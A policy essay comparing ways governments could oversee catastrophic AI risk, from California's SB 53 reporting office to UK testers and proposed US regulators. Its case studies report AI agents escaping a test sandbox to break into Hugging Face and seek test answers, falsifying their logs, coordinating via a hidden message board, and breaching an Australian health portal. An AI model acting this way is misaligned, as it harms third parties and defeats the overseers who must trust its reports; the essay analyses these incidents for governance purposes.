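None of these provisions lets the office enter a laboratory, test a model or order a company to switch one off. Developers also have a lot of control over the summaries. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, a developer sends one every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

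California had sensible reasons to pick Cal OES. It runs the state's cybersecurity centre, which already shares threat intelligence with federal and local agencies and receives developers' AI reports through its website. Another law, *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.Law), requires Cal OES to analyse how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through attacks that could cause mass casualties. If an AI system caused a disaster in California, Cal OES would coordinate the response, so some warning would help it.

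But the office has many other responsibilities. According to a California Senate budget paper, it helps communities recover from disasters, obtains federal aid through FEMA, distributes grants for crime victims and includes the state's Seismic Safety Commission. The governor's budget gave it $3 billion. AI is a small and unfamiliar part of its work, though it has been acquiring expertise. Someone who helped write a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 has since joined the office.

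*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best defence of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which officials can check and later use to write better rules. The argument depends on officials receiving that evidence.

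### The attack that did not need a report

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. The AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

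At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers incidents that cause deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack apparently caused none of these. It also covers some dangerous deception by models, and the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. But they did so during a test, and Mission Local notes that the reporting rules apply to incidents outside an evaluation.

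Cal OES applied a threshold that the legislature had written, so an office of AI experts might have reached the same conclusion. The problem was the law, which ignored near misses. An aviation regulator would want to know about two airliners that almost collided, even though nobody died. Near misses are most of the evidence officials will get about a risk such as loss of control over AI, where they hope never to see the full disaster.

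Cal OES does not appear to have made any other public use of its AI reports. Its first annual summary is not due until 2027, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many the office has received, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

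State prosecutors did much more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Fifteen states formed a coalition to demand more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

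Bonta is suing under California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which don't depend on a definition of a critical safety incident. Broad legal powers were more useful here than a broad list of hazards, though a lawsuit punishes past conduct and may take years.

California is now adding specialists. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. In September he ordered state agencies to draft new rules that revive the shutdown idea, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting proposals after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main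 ones:

- state safety standards for all AI developers, instead of standards that each company sets itself;
- independent testing while a model is in training, in development and in use;
- wider incident reporting;
- state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The title of the June version referred to a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Cal OES would still be useful under any of these plans, because it could advise on how to shut down a model without disrupting a hospital that depended on it, while people who understand the model decided whether a shutdown was necessary.

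### New York and the speed of reports

New York copied much of California's SB 53 but chose a different office to oversee AI developers. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and CalMatters (2025) reported that lawmakers would rewrite it largely to match the wording of the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that the oversight office would be in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

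A financial regulator knows little about neural networks, but it has experience examining powerful companies, protecting confidential information and imposing fines. This work is closer to AI oversight than disaster relief is. But the regulator may focus too much on whether a company has filed the right documents, and it would not coordinate the response if an AI system disabled the power grid.

The reporting deadlines suggest that an emergency office has less of an advantage than it might seem.

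| Event or rule | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | About two and a half days |
| California, if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York | 72 hours |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days from discovery |

An attack like the one in July would be over before New York's reporting deadline, even if the developer noticed it immediately. California's 24-hour rule is fast enough to help with a response, but it lets a developer notify any suitable police or public safety agency instead of Cal OES. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, so a 15-day rule might not have produced a report any sooner. Reports that arrive this late are mainly useful for investigating causes and preventing a repeat, which is work for specialists.

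### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the science department, employs technical researchers and tests models itself. It can check a model thoroughly if the developer agrees, but the British government gave it no legal power to demand access when it created the institute in 2023. Cal OES, by contrast, can receive information by law but has few means of checking it.

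That consent has been valuable. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute published its own evaluation six days later. California legislators' August briefing cites the British evaluation in describing what the model can do.

The institute has also survived political change. A Conservative government founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and a Labour government renamed it in 2025. The Prime Minister has since changed again, and the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December 2026, addresses its advice to Andy Burnham's government. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025. Both governments dropped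 "safety" from the name but kept the testers, which suggests that specialist bodies can survive by fitting their work to a new government's priorities, though they may drop unpopular work to do so.

### A health portal and a broken code

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not find out until September. The Prime Minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

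No emergency agency appears to have played a part, and it is hard to see what one could have done. Nobody told the Australian government about the incident for about three months, so none of the four designs would have led to a response during that time. A legal duty to notify the victim and the government would have helped more than a reorganisation.

Governments learned much sooner about a potentially more serious problem in December. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public and withheld the methods. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks, urged immediate action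 to upgrade cryptographic standards. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid.

Security agencies were the right bodies to handle this, because they employ mathematicians who can check such a discovery and can discuss it without revealing it to criminals. All-hazards bodies do not appear to have had a public role either. They would have one if attackers used the weaknesses to disable banks or power companies, and they would need some notice to prepare. Someone would have to remember to warn them, but the warning would not need to explain the mathematics. The NSA could simply tell FEMA that electronic payments might fail for a week.

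### How the designs compare

The table gives rough judgements on four criteria.

| | Expertise | Secret and company information | Power over budgets | Survival when governments change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office | Hard to build in every field | Good only if defence and intelligence agencies cooperate | Strong | One decision could end all the work |
| Separate specialists | Strong | Strong in their own field | Each controls only its own | Uneven |
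| Central coordinator | Borrowed from specialists | Good with the head of government's support | Weak unless a law adds it | Weak unless a law protects it |
| Independent assessor | Good on a small scale | Weak without a legal right to see it | None | Good with a statute and fixed terms |

### One office

The best argument for a single office is that it could make trade-offs nobody makes now. If its director believed that an extra $50 million would save more lives spent on checking how AI is used in nuclear warning systems than on another flood programme, the director could move the money. At present that would take an agreement between departments that report to different legislative committees. A single office could also decide quickly whether to restore a network after an AI-assisted blackout or leave it off while specialists looked for the AI system.

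Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a single office, because no President or Prime Minister is likely to give a risk office control of them or of relations with rival nuclear powers. An office for "all catastrophic risks" would in practice cover AI, pandemics, natural disasters and the consequences of a nuclear war, but it could do nothing to prevent such a war.

One American proposal would have put some AI and nuclear experts in the same department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. That department already contains the National Nuclear Security Administration, so AI evaluators would have colleagues with long experience of handling dangerous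 secrets, although the department does not decide when to use nuclear weapons.

A single office would also be easier to abolish. Suppose every change of government brings a 20% chance that any given office will close. With one office, the chance of losing everything is 20%. With three independent bodies, the chance of losing all three is only 0.8% (0.2³), but the chance of losing at least one, which would leave a gap, is about 49% (1 − 0.8³). Separate bodies offer less protection against total loss if the same politicians dislike all three.

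### Separate specialists

Specialists are the best choice when mistakes come from not knowing the subject. A generalist might not know that an AI model can recognise when it is being tested, or why an upgrade to missile defences could alarm a rival. An emergency agency could not have evaluated Mythos Preview, as the British institute did, or handled the cryptographic weaknesses, as the security agencies did.

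The three main AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 all follow this design. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
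| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Government safety standards and power to block release |
| Limits on how fast AI improves | Not a direct subject | Not a direct subject | Regulator could require them |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. It is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the delayed measures would start in September 2028, less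 than five months before the next presidential inauguration.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the bills before any can pass. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its own system. That is a big change from 2025, when a Senate committee tried to make some federal broadband money conditional on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

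A specialist regulator also needs enough expert staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule requiring tests before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, if Congress funds the staff.

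The regulator's independence matters too. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have appointed its head, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The President nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. A head who owed the job entirely to the Secretary might hesitate to block a model the administration wanted released. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business, so a regulator there could face pressure from colleagues.

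Specialists can do their jobs well and still miss dangers that fall between their fields. For example, if a military uses AI to interpret radar signals in its warning system, an AI institute may understand the model but have no access to the system, while the officers who run it may not know how the model fails.

### A central coordinator

The best argument for a coordinator is that it could bring those two groups together without taking over their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes a government-wide hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The hub would combine intelligence, planning and policy analysis from across the government. The proposal came from a forum of about 80 people in the US Capitol in September 2025. The forum found that federal efforts were fragmented and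 focused too much on current AI systems. The Future of Life Institute paid for the event, and participants did not have to endorse the proposals.

Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center in 2004, after agencies had failed to share what they knew before the September 2001 attacks. The centre combines intelligence from many agencies and can assign them roles in a plan, but the law forbids it to direct the operations that follow. A hub for AI and nuclear risk with the same powers could require a joint plan for checking AI in warning systems, but both departments could still give that plan a low priority.

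Some control over other departments' budgets would help a catastrophe coordinator. The White House drug policy office already reviews other departments' drug control budgets and certifies whether they are adequate. A catastrophe coordinator with the same power could refuse to certify a defence budget that had no money for testing AI in warning systems. The President could still overrule the coordinator, but would have to do so knowingly.

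The 2022 Act gave DHS a coordinating role without this kind of power, and Congress removed the presidential committee that might have supplied it. The SI Force is in the White House and can set developers a deadline within weeks, but another President could dissolve it just as fast. A coordinator created by statute, with access to the President and the right to review budgets, would avoid both weaknesses. It is the strongest of the four designs for a danger that crosses departments, as long as there are competent specialists to coordinate.

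### An independent assessor

An independent assessor has no programme to defend, so it can tell ministers that a plan won't work. It also needs far fewer people than an operating agency. The assessor could ask the same questions every year about nuclear war, AI and pandemics, and publish the answers that are safe to release.

Its weakness is that an assessor who needs a company's consent may be able to investigate only what the company allows, as the investigation of the July attack showed. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what its agents had done. The researchers found important details, including a hidden message board that the agents used. But Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards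 had worked.

A law could give an assessor a right of access to documents, staff and models. Nuclear secrets would be harder to obtain, because defence ministries would resist showing war plans to an outside body. A few assessors with security clearances could examine them in private and give the legislature a classified report. But an assessor can only recommend changes, so the country would be no safer if ministers did not act on them.

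### A chief risk officer

Britain's proposals for a chief risk officer fall between coordination and assessment. The Lords' 2021 version is closer to assessment because it includes an office for independent analysis. Their 2026 version places the officer under a Cabinet minister, which brings the role closer to coordination. Giving one person both jobs is risky, because an officer who helped write the national plan would have a reason to judge it leniently.

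Many banks divide risk management into "three lines of defence". Business units manage their own risks, a chief risk officer challenges them, and auditors check both. If government did the same, the science department would remain responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the Ministry of Defence for nuclear deterrence. A government chief risk officer would challenge both departments about weaknesses, and an outside body would report to Parliament on whether the departments had fixed them.

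The officer would need specific rights to make this work. On AI, the officer could require an exercise if nobody knew who could shut down a data centre. On nuclear war, the officer would have no say over weapons or diplomacy, but could ask whether officials had used their secret scenario for an attack on Britain to plan for hospitals and food supplies. Departments would take these questions more seriously if the Treasury had to see the answers before approving their budgets. A fixed six-year term would keep the officer in post through at least one general election, since Britain must hold one at least every five years.
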